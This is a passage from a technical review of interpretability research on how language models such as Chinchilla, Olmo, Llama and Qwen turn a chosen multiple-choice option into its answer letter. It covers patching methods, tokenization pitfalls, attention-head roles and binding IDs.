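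The filter also removes models that can't do the task. The two right answers differ, so a model that always gives the same letter never passes, and one that guesses at random among the four options passes in only 1 of 16 pairs.

But the filter can discard a large and unrepresentative part of the data. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy on their altered prompts, counting any output other than the right letter as an error:

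| Model | Colour questions, original | Colour questions, moved answer and random letters | ARC-Easy, original | ARC-Easy, moved answer and random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 74% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 60% | 73% | 22% |

On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, a filter that requires both answers to be right keeps at most 22% of the pairs for Qwen and at most 85% for Llama. Similar patching results would therefore show only that Qwen resembles Llama on the minority of items that Qwen answers correctly.

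The discarded items could also show how binding fails. A model might have the right position at the final token and then retrieve the wrong letter, or never find the right option. Filtered experiments can't distinguish these failures because they contain neither. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining errors as a possible extension. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) studies errors directly. It adds three permutations of the letters and their order to the original arrangement, and examines internal states at the text of both the right option and the leading wrong one.

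### Checking the tokens

Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. In a prompt that ends with "Answer:", the label in the list of options may be the plain token, while the natural next token includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found no agreed convention. Some researchers put the space in the prompt and score the plain letter, and others score the letter with the space.

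If a head copies the "A" without a space from the list and the researcher measures only the logit of "A" with a space before it, patching may understate the head's effect. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, avoids this mismatch by putting a space before each label in the list. With the Llama tokenizer, for example, the label and the answer are then the same token. Putting an open bracket before both the label and the answer also helps, but the researcher still has to check that the tokenizer doesn't merge the bracket with the letter.

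Patching can also go wrong when the options differ in length. If one colour takes two tokens and its replacement takes one, every later token shifts by one position. A patch at token 30 may then copy the state of a line break onto a letter. Researchers can avoid this by choosing colours with the same number of tokens or by matching tokens by their role in the prompt.

### Matching by content or by symbol

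Matching by role is ambiguous when we patch at the option boundaries, because each option has its own boundary and the options have moved. Suppose we save the state at the line break after "white", and white has a different label in the second prompt. We could put the state after "white" again or after the option that now has white's old label. Wong and colleagues call these content-aligned and symbol-aligned patching, respectively. They apply the same rule to the correct option and to the option that traded places with it.

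The experiments make two kinds of change, moving content and moving symbols. In the table below, the prompt that supplies the states lists A white, B grey, C black and D brown. White is the right answer in both prompts, but its letter is A in the supplying prompt and C in the receiving prompt.

| Receiving prompt | Matching by | The state after "white" goes to | What the two places share |
|---|---|---|---|
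| Moved content: A black, B grey, C white, D brown | Content | End of "C white" | Content |
| Moved content | Symbol | End of "A black" | Symbol and position |
| Moved symbols: C white, B grey, A black, D brown | Content | End of "C white" | Content and position |
| Moved symbols | Symbol | End of "A black" | Symbol |

Neither kind of change alone can fully separate the effects of symbol, content and position. When only the content moves, matching by symbol also matches by position. When only the symbols move, matching by content also matches by position. An effect that depends on the symbol should appear under symbol-aligned patching with both kinds of change.

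The expected result also depends on whether a researcher transfers the whole state vector or only the part that a linear probe uses to predict the option's correctness. Wong and colleagues present symbol-aligned patching as a test of whether the signal is attached to the symbol, but this is less clear when only the probe's part is transferred. White is right in both prompts, so its correctness score should be high in both, and copying the score from white to white changes almost nothing. Symbol-aligned patching gives the high score to black, which has the label A, and the low score to white. If later layers use the score, the output should change from C to A, even if the score encodes only whether an option is correct and nothing about letters.

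Transferring the whole vector tests something different, because the line break after "white" can also hold information about the label A that came before it. Content-aligned patching copies this information to an option that is now labeled C. If the output changes to A, later layers must be getting information about the letter or its old position from the option boundary, not only from the label in the receiving prompt. When the symbols are moved, white is first in both prompts, so the old position can't explain the change.

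## First view: attention heads look up the label of the chosen answer

The oldest of the four accounts comes from Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla 70B. On this account, the model computes which option is right before it selects a letter. Information about that option reaches the final token, where a small group of attention heads uses it to find the option's label in the list and copy the letter to the output.

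Earlier circuit studies had mostly used small models. For example, the circuit for the sentence about Mary, John and the apple came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know whether the same methods would work on a model about 600 times as large. Multiple choice was a good test because turning a known answer into a letter is a simple procedure, yet only the largest Chinchilla model could do it. They did not study how the model retrieves the knowledge it needs to judge the options.

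### Which components raise the right letter

If we treat the rescaling factor as fixed, the direct effect of one component on the logits for prompt p is

```
Δ(p) = W_U · f(p) / RMS(p)
```

where f(p) is the component's output at the final token and RMS(p) is the root mean square of the final residual state, by which Chinchilla's normalisation divides. One run of the model supplies f(p) for every component, so nobody has to run the model 5,200 times, once for each head and MLP.

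Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average over the four letters, which removes any push that all four share:

```
Δ_net(B) = Δ(B) − [Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + Δ(D)] / 4
```

A component that adds 2 to every letter's logit now scores 0. One that adds 1.5 to B and 0.3 to each of the others scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 for B. The score is always three quarters of the gap between B and the average of the other three letters, so it is a rescaled logit difference. But this score hides the components that make the model answer with a letter rather than some other token. The team found several of these while exploring the model but didn't study them further.

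The prompts came from six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, on the assumption that the circuit would be easier to find there. Each prompt began with a line about a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic, and contained no worked examples. Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect on the correct letter. These 45 components are less than 1% of the model's total.

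The 80% is a share of the positive effects only, so it leaves out components that consistently lower the right letter's logit. Suppose the positive effects add up to 10 logits and the negative ones to −4 (the numbers are invented). The 45 components would then contribute 8 logits, which is more than the net total of 6. The figure therefore shows that the positive effects are concentrated in these components, but not that the components are enough to produce the answer.

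Lieberum and colleagues tested this with a patching experiment. While the model processed one exam question, they replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a question with a different answer. They did this for each of the four letters, with 128 prompts per letter, and recovered most of the accuracy and loss that the model achieves on the prompts that supplied the outputs.

The two prompts in each pair were independent exam questions that differed in wording and length. This makes the result more impressive than a patch between two near-copies of one prompt, because the information in the 45 components still works in an unrelated question. But the team chose these components because they directly promote the correct letter, so it is less surprising that they can promote a letter in another run. The result also leaves open how the components get the information.

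### Four kinds of head

To find out, the team examined where the 32 heads attend from the final token. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a head may attend strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero and get almost nothing from it. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that token. Most of the heads fell roughly into four groups:

| Kind of head | Where it attends from the final token | Suggested role |
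|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the right option | Raises the letter at that label |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label, whatever the answer | Unclear on its own |
| Uniform | All the labels, about equally | Unclear |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | Strengthens information that is already there |

The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp, and a few heads fit none of them. The role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention patterns and their position late in the network.

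The single letter heads are puzzling. Of the four labels, only D could in general contain the answer, so a head that always reads B can't determine from it whether B is right. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that several such heads might together work as a general method, though none could alone. The 13 MLPs are specialised too. Most contribute strongly to one or two letters when those are right, and contribute little or even do harm when the answer is another letter. Good performance across all four letters may come partly from components that each handle only some of them. Someone from the project mentioned a hunch, in the discussion under co-author Nanda's summary of the study, that some letter-specific heads were correct letter heads in an early stage of development, but the team never investigated this.

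They focused on the correct letter heads, which seem to follow a rule that works for any answer. One of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), has the largest direct effect of any component in the model.

### From the option's text to its letter

In the ribbon prompt, where green is option B, the proposed path starts at the word "green". Attention heads called content gatherers move information from the last tokens of the correct option's text to the final token.

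Lieberum and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the correct letter heads. They patched only the connection between one earlier component's output at the final token and the query of a correct letter head, then measured how the head's attention to the labels changed. L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent effect. It attends to the end of the correct option, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20. These heads sometimes divide their attention between the ends of several options, which may reflect uncertainty in the model's prediction. Three more heads, in layers 26, 32 and 35, also had strong effects, but they attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. They may clean up or strengthen the information moved by the content gatherers.

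It makes sense for a head to read the end of an option, since the causal mask allows only the last of an option's tokens to attend to its whole text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, where heads that copy whole words attend to the last token of a word that the tokenizer has split into several.

L24 H18 has a small direct effect on the right letter, but its total effect is large and stands out among the 45 components. So the head probably works through later components rather than supplying the letter itself, as the change in the correct letter heads' attention suggests.

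Next, a correct letter head at the final token computes a query from the residual stream, which now includes the gatherers' contribution, and matches it against the labels. According to Lieberum and colleagues, this query has two parts. One matches every label, which would explain why these heads attend to almost nothing else. The other depends on the question and matches one particular label, here the "B" in the list.

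The head then copies the letter, using information in the label's value vector. To find where that information comes from, the team calculated, at each depth, how much a correct letter head would raise a letter's score if it put all its attention on that letter's label. The effect grew steadily through the layers and was about the same whichever option was right. It came almost entirely from MLPs at the label tokens, mostly after layer 15. The team calls these "symbol binding MLPs", but they strengthen the letter's identity at its own label without linking it to an option's text. The correct letter heads also differ in which MLPs they draw on.

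Each label carries its own letter in a form ready to be copied, whether or not its option is correct. The query at the final token determines which of the four letters is copied. The team hypothesizes that the amplification heads then strengthen that letter as a last step.

### Three dimensions and a tetrahedron

If a correct letter head really matches a query to one of four labels, it should need only a small part of its capacity for this. To test that, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries from the final token and keys from the labels on 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average over the prompts and the remainder:

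```
q = q_avg + q'
k = k_avg + k'

q · k = q_avg·k_avg + q'·k_avg + q_avg·k' + q'·k'
```

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't favour one of them. The third would favour the right label if that label's key contained a mark that any query could detect. But in every correct letter head, only the fourth term distinguished the right label from the others, so the head needs both a query that varies with the answer and keys that vary with the label.

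The next step was singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance in the centred queries and keys, depending on the head, and 80% to 90% of the variance in the values.

The team then discarded everything outside these three directions. With compressed queries, keys and values, the direct effect of the correct letter heads hardly changed. To measure the total effect, they computed the heads' attention from the compressed queries and keys of one prompt and inserted it into the run on another. The loss was the same as when they used the full vectors. So up to 35% of the variance in the queries and keys could go without affecting which label the heads choose. (This test patched only the correct letter heads, so both versions recovered less of the model's performance than patching all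 45 components.)

In a plot of the three directions for L40 H62, the keys form four tight clusters, one for each label, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. Queries from questions with the answer B point towards the B keys, and likewise for the other letters. The queries are more spread out than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys stay the same whatever the answer, while the queries vary with how certain the model is.

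The tetrahedron is weak evidence for the look-up account. The centres of any four clusters fit into three dimensions once we subtract their mean, and they form a regular tetrahedron if they are equally far apart. Any encoding that keeps four options well apart could look like this. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a tetrahedron in newer models too, but in the outputs of heads that mostly attend to the ends of the options. The stronger evidence is that the queries line up with the matching keys and that the heads work just as well in the compressed space.

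The alignment is also imperfect. In every correct letter head, the average queries and keys of at least two letters overlap significantly, so a single head may often fail to distinguish, say, C from D. The heads could still get the answer right as a group if different heads confuse different pairs, but the study doesn't test this.

Lieberum and colleagues summarise the heads in a few lines of pseudocode. In simplified form:

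```
wanted = item number held at the final token          # query
for each label in the list:
    match[label] = wanted · item_number(label)        # key
best = the label with the highest match
raise the logit of the letter at best                 # value
```

The model's attention weights form a smooth distribution, so an ambiguous query can raise the scores of two letters at once. The name "item number" is only the team's best guess. With the labels A to D, a code for the item number looks the same as a code for the letter. When the team changed the labels, the item-number interpretation held only partly.

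The query is unlikely to encode only a position in the text, such as "token 110". The patched attention still worked even though it came from prompts of other lengths, in which the labels were at other positions.

### Could the labels already contain the answer?

A simpler method would be to store the letter B at the word "green" and later copy it from there to the final token, but this can't be the main way Chinchilla gets the letter. This method resembles an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed it. For it to work, the heads that write the answer would have to attend to the option texts. But of the 32 heads with a high direct effect, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 took much from anywhere other than the introduction, the labels and the end of the prompt.

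The labels themselves pose a harder problem, since each can record whether an earlier option was right. Lieberum and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the right label from such records alone. Each label gets a score equal to the number of wrong options before it, unless the right option has already appeared, in which case the head ignores the label. If the right option is C, the scores are:

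| Label | Wrong options before it | Right option already seen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | 0 |
| B | 1 | No | 1 |
| C | 2 | No | 2 |
| D | 2 | Yes | Ignored |

The procedure selects C, although nothing at the label C indicates that its option is right. It works for all four answers and can use the same query on every question. No content gatherer has to move any information to the final token. The team thinks it plausible that L30 H45, a head outside the four groups, uses some variant of this procedure.

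Later work makes the idea more credible. Wong and colleagues looked at the states of the label tokens in Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B on colour questions. The states for each letter separated according to whether the option just before it was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. Records of this kind therefore exist in at least some models, but this doesn't show that any head uses them.

Two results count against the idea that Chinchilla's correct letter heads identify the right label from the keys alone. If they did, the term q_avg·k' would have singled out that label, and it didn't. Patching the connection from L24 H18 to the query also moved the heads' attention, which shouldn't happen if the query doesn't matter. The match between query and key could still partly rely on information recorded at the labels. A commenter under Nanda's summary saw no reason why a model shouldn't combine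 several features, such as "nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it".

### Weak points in the evidence

Lieberum and colleagues also patched each of the 45 components separately to measure its total effect, which agreed only loosely with its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One of them was L40 H62, the head that best illustrates the account, so this head changes the answer less than its direct effect would suggest. The team had no satisfying explanation. Later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or the discrepancy may come from mixing states from two prompts or from assuming a fixed rescaling factor.

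The total effect of each component varied widely across 1,024 prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a clear effect on some prompts. On prompts with the answer B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that patching in a component's output from such a prompt tended to lower B relative to the other letters. This is hard to reconcile with the success of patching all 45 together. The team suspected that backup heads were responsible but didn't confirm this.

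Because of these oddities, the list of components may include false positives. The team thought total effects were the right way to filter them out, but gave up on this because the measurements were so erratic. The joint patch is good evidence that the 45 components are sufficient as a group, but later layers may undo everything that some of them contribute.

The joint patch also gives no evidence about earlier stages. It inserts the answer from another run near the end of the path, so it would succeed however the model had found that answer. The evidence for the earlier stages comes from a preliminary analysis in an appendix, and the team marks some connections in its circuit diagram as unproven.

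The largest gap in this account is at the content gatherers. They attend to the right option, so something must already distinguish it from the distractors. Lieberum and colleagues didn't establish how an option's meaning collects at its last tokens, or how the gatherers' query comes to match the right option. They speculate that the query is a compressed form of the question, which the head compares with each option's content. If so, the gatherers would select the answer as well as move it. Sun and colleagues consider their own option-reading heads closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads. They stress that the Chinchilla study identified this route without explaining the computation behind it.

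It is also uncertain how far the account extends beyond Chinchilla, a closed model that outsiders can't examine. Lieberum and colleagues report that mostly the same components, including the same correct letter heads, were responsible for the model's answers to their artificial word-fragment questions, but they don't show these results. Nanda described the search for such circuits as a "many month manual slog", which helps explain why the team didn't repeat it on a second model.

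Evidence from open models is mixed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text, by selecting heads that attend to one option label much more than to the others. A single letter head could pass that test as easily as a correct letter head.

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) tested more directly which token of an option best reveals the right answer, by comparing each token's key with the query at the final token. In Llama-3.1 8B, the label was almost useless without worked examples, and the full stop and line break at the end of the option were most useful. With five worked examples in the prompt, the label was a good guide for certain heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues call the result without examples consistent with the Chinchilla study, but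 this is doubtful because Chinchilla's correct letter heads found the right label without any worked examples. It seems more likely that the two models differ, or that the prompt format affects which tokens the heads use.

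## Second view: a few middle layers settle the answer and later layers raise its letter

The Chinchilla study started from the heads that write the letter and worked backwards. Wiegreffe and colleagues followed the prompt's last token through the layers of three open models much smaller than Chinchilla. On their account, a few layers settle which option the model picks, mainly through attention heads, and the layers after them turn that choice into a high score for one letter.

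The models studied are the best performers from each of three families: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Olmo and Llama both have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer, and Qwen has 28 layers with 12 heads per layer. All three score more than 20 points above chance on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU.

### Where the answer flips

Both prompts in a typical pair state that corn is yellow, then ask what colour it is. Yellow is option A in the original prompt and option B in the counterfactual. Both prompts end with "The correct answer is:", so the final token is a colon. The experiment patches the colon's state from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time.

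In Olmo, inserting the state from any layer before 24 leaves the answer at A, while inserting the state after layer 24 or any later layer changes it to B. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so layer 24 is the 25th of 32, rather late to be called a middle layer.

The later patches succeed even though layers 25 to 31 can still attend to the original list, in which yellow is option A. Those layers don't restore A, so the information at the colon after layer 24 is enough to decide the output.

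The failed patches are harder to interpret. The colon may hold nothing about the answer after layer 23, or it may already hold the new answer, which layer 24 then overwrites with information from the original list. Wiegreffe and colleagues allow for both. So the sweep finds the last layer at which the list can still overwrite what the colon holds, and information about the answer may have arrived there earlier.

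The failed patches also suggest how layer 24 works, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. An attention head in layer 24 computes its query at the colon from the colon's state after layer 23. In the patched run, that state comes entirely from the prompt where B is right. If the query encoded "fetch option B", the head would have fetched B. But the model still answered A, so the query probably contains something that both prompts share, such as "yellow" or "the option that fits". If so, the difference between A and B must come from the keys and values at earlier tokens.

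If Olmo resembles its predecessor, Olmo-7B-SFT, layer 24 settles the model's own choice, whether or not that choice is correct. In the first version of the paper, from July 2024, Wiegreffe and colleagues sorted Olmo-7B-SFT's HellaSwag answers by letter and by correctness. The patching and projection curves both depended on which letter the model was going to output, but looked much the same whether that letter was right or wrong.

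### From a layer to a head

When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the attention and MLP outputs separately on HellaSwag, the effect came mainly from attention in layer 24. They then patched the heads in layers 22 to 31 one at a time and found that a single head was responsible for the layer-24 effect.

This last test used a subset of HellaSwag, not Colors. Layer 24 is the key layer on both datasets, with small additional effects from layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag, so the same head may well play the same role on Colors, though that is an extrapolation.

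The layer-24 head may matter so much, even though later heads also promote the right letter, because those heads depend on its output. Suppose we patch only a head in layer 26 so that it pushes up B. The colon token still holds the choice of A from layer 24, and heads in layers 27 and 29 can still act on it, so A may stay ahead. Patching the layer-24 head instead changes what all the later heads receive. This explanation fits the results, but it assumes that the later heads use what the layer-24 head wrote.

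The sharp transition in Olmo doesn't occur in every model. In the first version of the paper, which used two-option questions and older models, Wiegreffe and colleagues again found one decisive layer in Olmo-7B-SFT, this time layer 21. But in Llama2-13B-Chat, which has 40 layers, patches became gradually more effective between layers 15 and 21. The abstract of that version attributed the choice of letter to a single middle layer, while the version they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, attributes it to "a few middle layers".

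A gradual curve like the one for Llama2 is ambiguous because it's an average over many questions. Suppose the patched model gives the new letter an average probability of 50% after layer 18. Every question could be halfway through a slow transition, or half the questions could have flipped completely while the other half haven't started. In the second case, each question would have a sharp transition at its own depth, and the model would settle easy and hard questions at different layers. Plotting the flip layer for each question would show which case is true.

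A sharp step in the average is easier to interpret than a gradual change, which could come from averaging many steps at different layers. Gradual changes can't average to a single step, so if nearly all of Olmo's change on Colors occurs at layer 24, most of the individual questions must flip there too.

### Why the letter becomes visible later

In the same model, Olmo, vocabulary projection points to later layers than patching does. The right letter's score and probability rise most at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers after the point where patching can change the answer.

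The results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Let h be the colon's state after layer 24. Projection multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, while a later attention head computes its query with its own matrix, W_Q:

```
what projection reads:        W_U · LN(h)
what a later head's query is: W_Q · LN(h)
```

Suppose the layer-24 head adds a vector c that represents the choice of B. If c is nearly perpendicular to the differences between the four letters' rows of W_U, adding it barely changes the gaps between their projected scores. A later head can still respond to c if its W_Q is sensitive to that direction. B stands out in the projection only after this later head uses c to raise B's score. Patching works as soon as c is present, because the experimenter reads the output after the later layers have run.

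An idealised version of the sequence in Olmo would look like this:

| State of the colon after | What it contains | Projection | Effect of patching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23 | No choice that survives layer 24 | No clear leader | Answer stays |
| Layer 24 | The choice, in an internal form | No clear leader | Answer flips |
| Layer 26 | The choice and some of its letter | The letter pulls ahead | Answer flips |
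| Layer 29 | A strong signal for the letter | The letter leads clearly | Answer flips |

Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly suggest that a hidden state can encode the answer a couple of layers before further processing raises the score of the matching letter.

Projection might work badly at these depths and miss the letter even if it were there. The first version of the paper included a control for this, in which Wiegreffe and colleagues also applied projection to the colour questions without options, where the right output is the colour word. In Llama2-13B-Chat, projection assigned noticeable probability to the colour word from layer 18 onwards. With options, the answer letters reached that level only at layer 23. Projection can therefore detect some answers at layer 18, which makes it less likely that the delay is only a fault of the method. In Olmo-7B-SFT, however, the corresponding layers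 were 22 and 23, and a gap of one layer is weak evidence.

When the letters first appeared, the older models did not yet clearly separate them. The predicted letter took a decisive lead only around layer 30 in Olmo-7B-SFT and layer 32 in Llama2-13B-Chat. In Olmo-7B-SFT, that is nine layers after the layer where patching could change the answer.

We can't tell from the delay whether the model internally represents the answer as a list position or as an encoded form of the letter. Patching between lists that both run from A to D can't distinguish these either, because each position has the same letter in both lists.

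### What attention and the MLPs contribute

Projecting the outputs of attention and the MLPs separately shows what each contributes directly to the letters' logits. On HellaSwag, attention and the MLP in Olmo's layer 29 both raise these logits considerably. But the MLPs raise all four by about the same amount, so they add almost nothing to the right letter's lead, which comes from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29.

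In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads give any answer letter a noticeable score. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the heads that raise the letters as a group are generally the same ones that favour one letter over the others, so they help determine both that the output is a letter and which letter it is. The MLPs mostly help only to make the output a letter.

Some of the heads specialise in particular letters. The first version of the paper gives counts for Olmo-7B-SFT with two options. Wiegreffe and colleagues identified 13 components, mostly attention heads, that clearly preferred one letter:

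| Behaviour | Components |
|---|---|
| Always favours A, less strongly when the model predicts B | 3 |
| Always favours B, less strongly when the model predicts A | 4 |
| Favours whichever letter the model predicts | 3 |
| Active only when the model predicts B, and then weakly | 3 |

Only the three heads that follow the prediction resemble Chinchilla's correct letter heads. A head that always favours one letter cannot choose the right answer alone, but it can still help, because its push towards that letter weakens when the model is going to choose another. For example, with invented numbers, if one head adds 3 to A's logit when the answer is A and 1 when it is B, and another adds 3 to B's logit when the answer is B and 1 when it is A, together they give the right letter a lead of 2 in both cases.

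The result for the MLPs covers only their direct contribution, so an MLP could still help a later head by changing how the model represents the choice internally. The result is also an average over many questions, which can hide specialisation. An MLP that helps when the answer is B and hurts when it's something else may average out near zero.

### Logits and probabilities can both mislead

Wiegreffe and colleagues plot most of their results as both logits and probabilities. Logits show when a component lowers a wrong letter's score, while probabilities show how the letters compare with the rest of the vocabulary. Probabilities are also easier to compare between models, since each model has its own scale of logits.

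The following invented numbers show how each measure can go wrong. B is the correct letter, and one other token represents the rest of the vocabulary.

| Change | Logit of B | Logits of A, C and D | Logit of other token | B's lead over the other letters | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Every token gains 6 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.09% |
| A, C and D lose 4 | 3 | −2 | 10 | 5 | 0.09% |
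| All four letters gain 9 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 45% |

Adding 6 to every token's logit triples B's logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logit alone makes the model seem to have become more certain. Olmo's last layer boosts all tokens' logits in this way, with no effect on the probabilities. If the logits of A, C and D instead fall by 4, B pulls far ahead of the other letters, but its probability stays at 0.09% because the other token still dominates. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would miss the component that raised B above the other letters.

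The last row resembles what Olmo's MLPs do. B's probability jumps from almost nothing to 45%, but B is no more favored over C than before. A plot of probabilities would make this layer look like the one that picks the answer. B's lead over the other letters is more reliable here, though it can't show whether the model is about to output a letter at all.

This distinction also helps explain what worked examples do. Most of the experiments put three solved questions before the actual one (3-shot). Compared with prompts without examples (0-shot), these raise the logits of all four letters in Olmo's layers 29 to 31. They also raise the predicted letter's logit far above every other token's, so it gets nearly all the probability. Without examples, the predicted letter doesn't get nearly all the probability, but accuracy is similar because it only compares the four letters with each other.

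Examples in the prompt seem to do more than teach the model to reply with a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that the key layers depend on the number of examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B's labels became a good guide to the answer only after five examples, which also suggests that examples can change how the model reaches the answer. A layer number from 3-shot prompts may therefore not apply to the same model without examples.

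### Llama and Qwen

The paper's appendix shows similar patterns for the other two models, but the key layers differ, even between Olmo and Llama, which have the same number of layers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues don't single out a decisive layer for the letters A to D, and the four letters' curves look similar.

Qwen, which has 28 layers, favours A fairly strongly at layer 20, even when another letter is correct. From layer 22 onwards, the four letters behave similarly. Wiegreffe and colleagues think the early preference may reflect how common the token "A" is in ordinary text, so it may not be a step towards an answer. The curves include only questions that Qwen got right, so later layers always overrode the preference when the answer wasn't A. Anyone who took the leading letter at layer 20 as the model's provisional answer would often be wrong.

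The general pattern therefore has support from three model families, but the precise version, with one layer and one head, comes from Olmo. In Llama2-13B-Chat, more heads contributed to the answer letters than in Olmo-7B-SFT. Projection and patching also gave very different results for what the Llama model's attention and MLPs do, and Wiegreffe and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Agreement with the Chinchilla account

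Both studies find that information about the chosen option reaches the final token before a small number of attention heads raise the letter's score. In both, the component that most influences the answer differs from the one that writes the letter. Patching Olmo's layer 24 flips the answer, although later layers make the largest direct contributions. Chinchilla's content gatherer, L24 H18, plays a similar role.

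The head in Olmo's layer 24 might then be a content gatherer, and the heads in layers 26 to 29 might include correct letter heads. The failed patches before layer 24 fit this idea. A correct letter head's query varies with the answer, so if the layer-24 head were one, a state from the other prompt should have redirected it, and it didn't. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching and projection and didn't trace which tokens these heads attend to. One could test the idea by patching only the connection from the layer-24 head to the later heads' queries and seeing whether their attention moves to a different label, as Lieberum and colleagues did in Chinchilla.

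Chinchilla and Olmo carry out these steps at different depths. In Chinchilla, the main content gatherer is in layer 24 of 80 and the strongest correct letter head is in layer 40, so both appear by the middle of the network. Olmo carries out the corresponding steps in its last quarter. The number of layers alone can't explain this difference, because Llama2-13B-Chat has only 40 layers and still becomes sensitive to patching near the middle, between layers 15 and 21. The layer where a step happens in one model, even as a fraction of depth, is therefore a poor guide to where it happens in another.

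The findings about MLPs also differ. The 13 MLPs that Lieberum and colleagues selected in Chinchilla mostly favour one or two letters, while Olmo's raise all four. Part of this difference may come from how the 13 were selected, because the Chinchilla team's score leaves out any effect that all four letters share, so Olmo's MLPs would have scored close to zero.

In Chinchilla, MLPs strengthen each letter at its own label. The Olmo results show no counterpart, but the experiments couldn't have found one because Wiegreffe and colleagues patched and projected only the final token, a restriction Wong and colleagues also note. An MLP at the label "B" could be essential for making that letter available to later heads without changing the finding that attention contributes most at the colon.

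The same restriction applies to the choice itself. The answer becomes fixed at the colon in layer 24, but the head there must get its information from earlier tokens. The model could have identified yellow as the right option at layer 10 and stored that result at the end of the option, where the layer-24 head later read it. Or it could have compared the options only when the layer-24 head matched its query against them. Both would produce the same flip at layer 24, and telling them apart requires patching the option tokens.

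## Third view: the model stores a list position and then looks up the letter

In Olmo, patching can change the answer after layer 24, but the right letter doesn't score above the others in the projection until layer 26. On the third view, the final token stores the right option's position in the list during this gap. If the right option is the third one, the token stores "third" without any letter, and a later layer looks up the letter printed at that position. The same stored state would produce C in a list labelled A to D, and R in a list labelled Q, Z, R, X.

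Lieberum and colleagues guessed that Chinchilla's correct letter heads look for an "item number", but this held only partly when they changed the labels. Better evidence comes from research on how models keep several facts in a text separate, and from an experiment designed to swap the position but not the letter.

### Marks that tie words together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B prompts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model must know which country belongs to him. They propose that it attaches a matching internal mark, a binding ID, to the two words of each pair. The mark depends on whether the pair comes first or second, and is the same for any name or country. The model simply adds it to the word's own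 vector:

```
state at "France"   = vector for France   + country mark 1
state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country mark 2
```

(The names have marks of their own, and name mark 2 matches country mark 2.)

If this is right, we can estimate the difference between the marks by subtracting the first country's state from the second's and averaging over many prompts. Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which swapped the marks without moving the countries.

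| Marks exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between the two countries would have given an accuracy near 50%. The last row is the best evidence, because a second exchange would be unlikely to repair the model if the first had only damaged it. Replacing the estimated difference with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher.

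The model seems to assign these marks, such as "second pair", while reading and to keep them afterwards. They aren't locations in the text, since the answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the positional information so that the two names or the two countries traded places.

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of states varies most, to identify a small subspace that mainly encodes the order of the entity-attribute pairs. They call this code the ordering ID. When they edited a state along the ordering direction, the model tended to bind the same entity to a different attribute. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats the ordering ID as a more precise description of what binding IDs do. In its example of a blue cup and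 a green bowl, the ID keeps "cup" with "blue".

A labelled option is also a pair. If "C" and "white" both carried the mark for third place, the model could go from "white" to "third" and from there to "C". But Feng and Steinhardt report that in one question-answering task the model uses another mechanism, which they call direct binding. So we can't assume that the model links letters to options the way it links people to countries.

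### Short lists and long ones

Position becomes a poor predictor of the model's answer as lists grow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of bound items, such as people and the foods they love. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but it explained only about 20% of the patched model's answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbours of the group that the position indicated, such as the ninth or eleventh group instead of the tenth.

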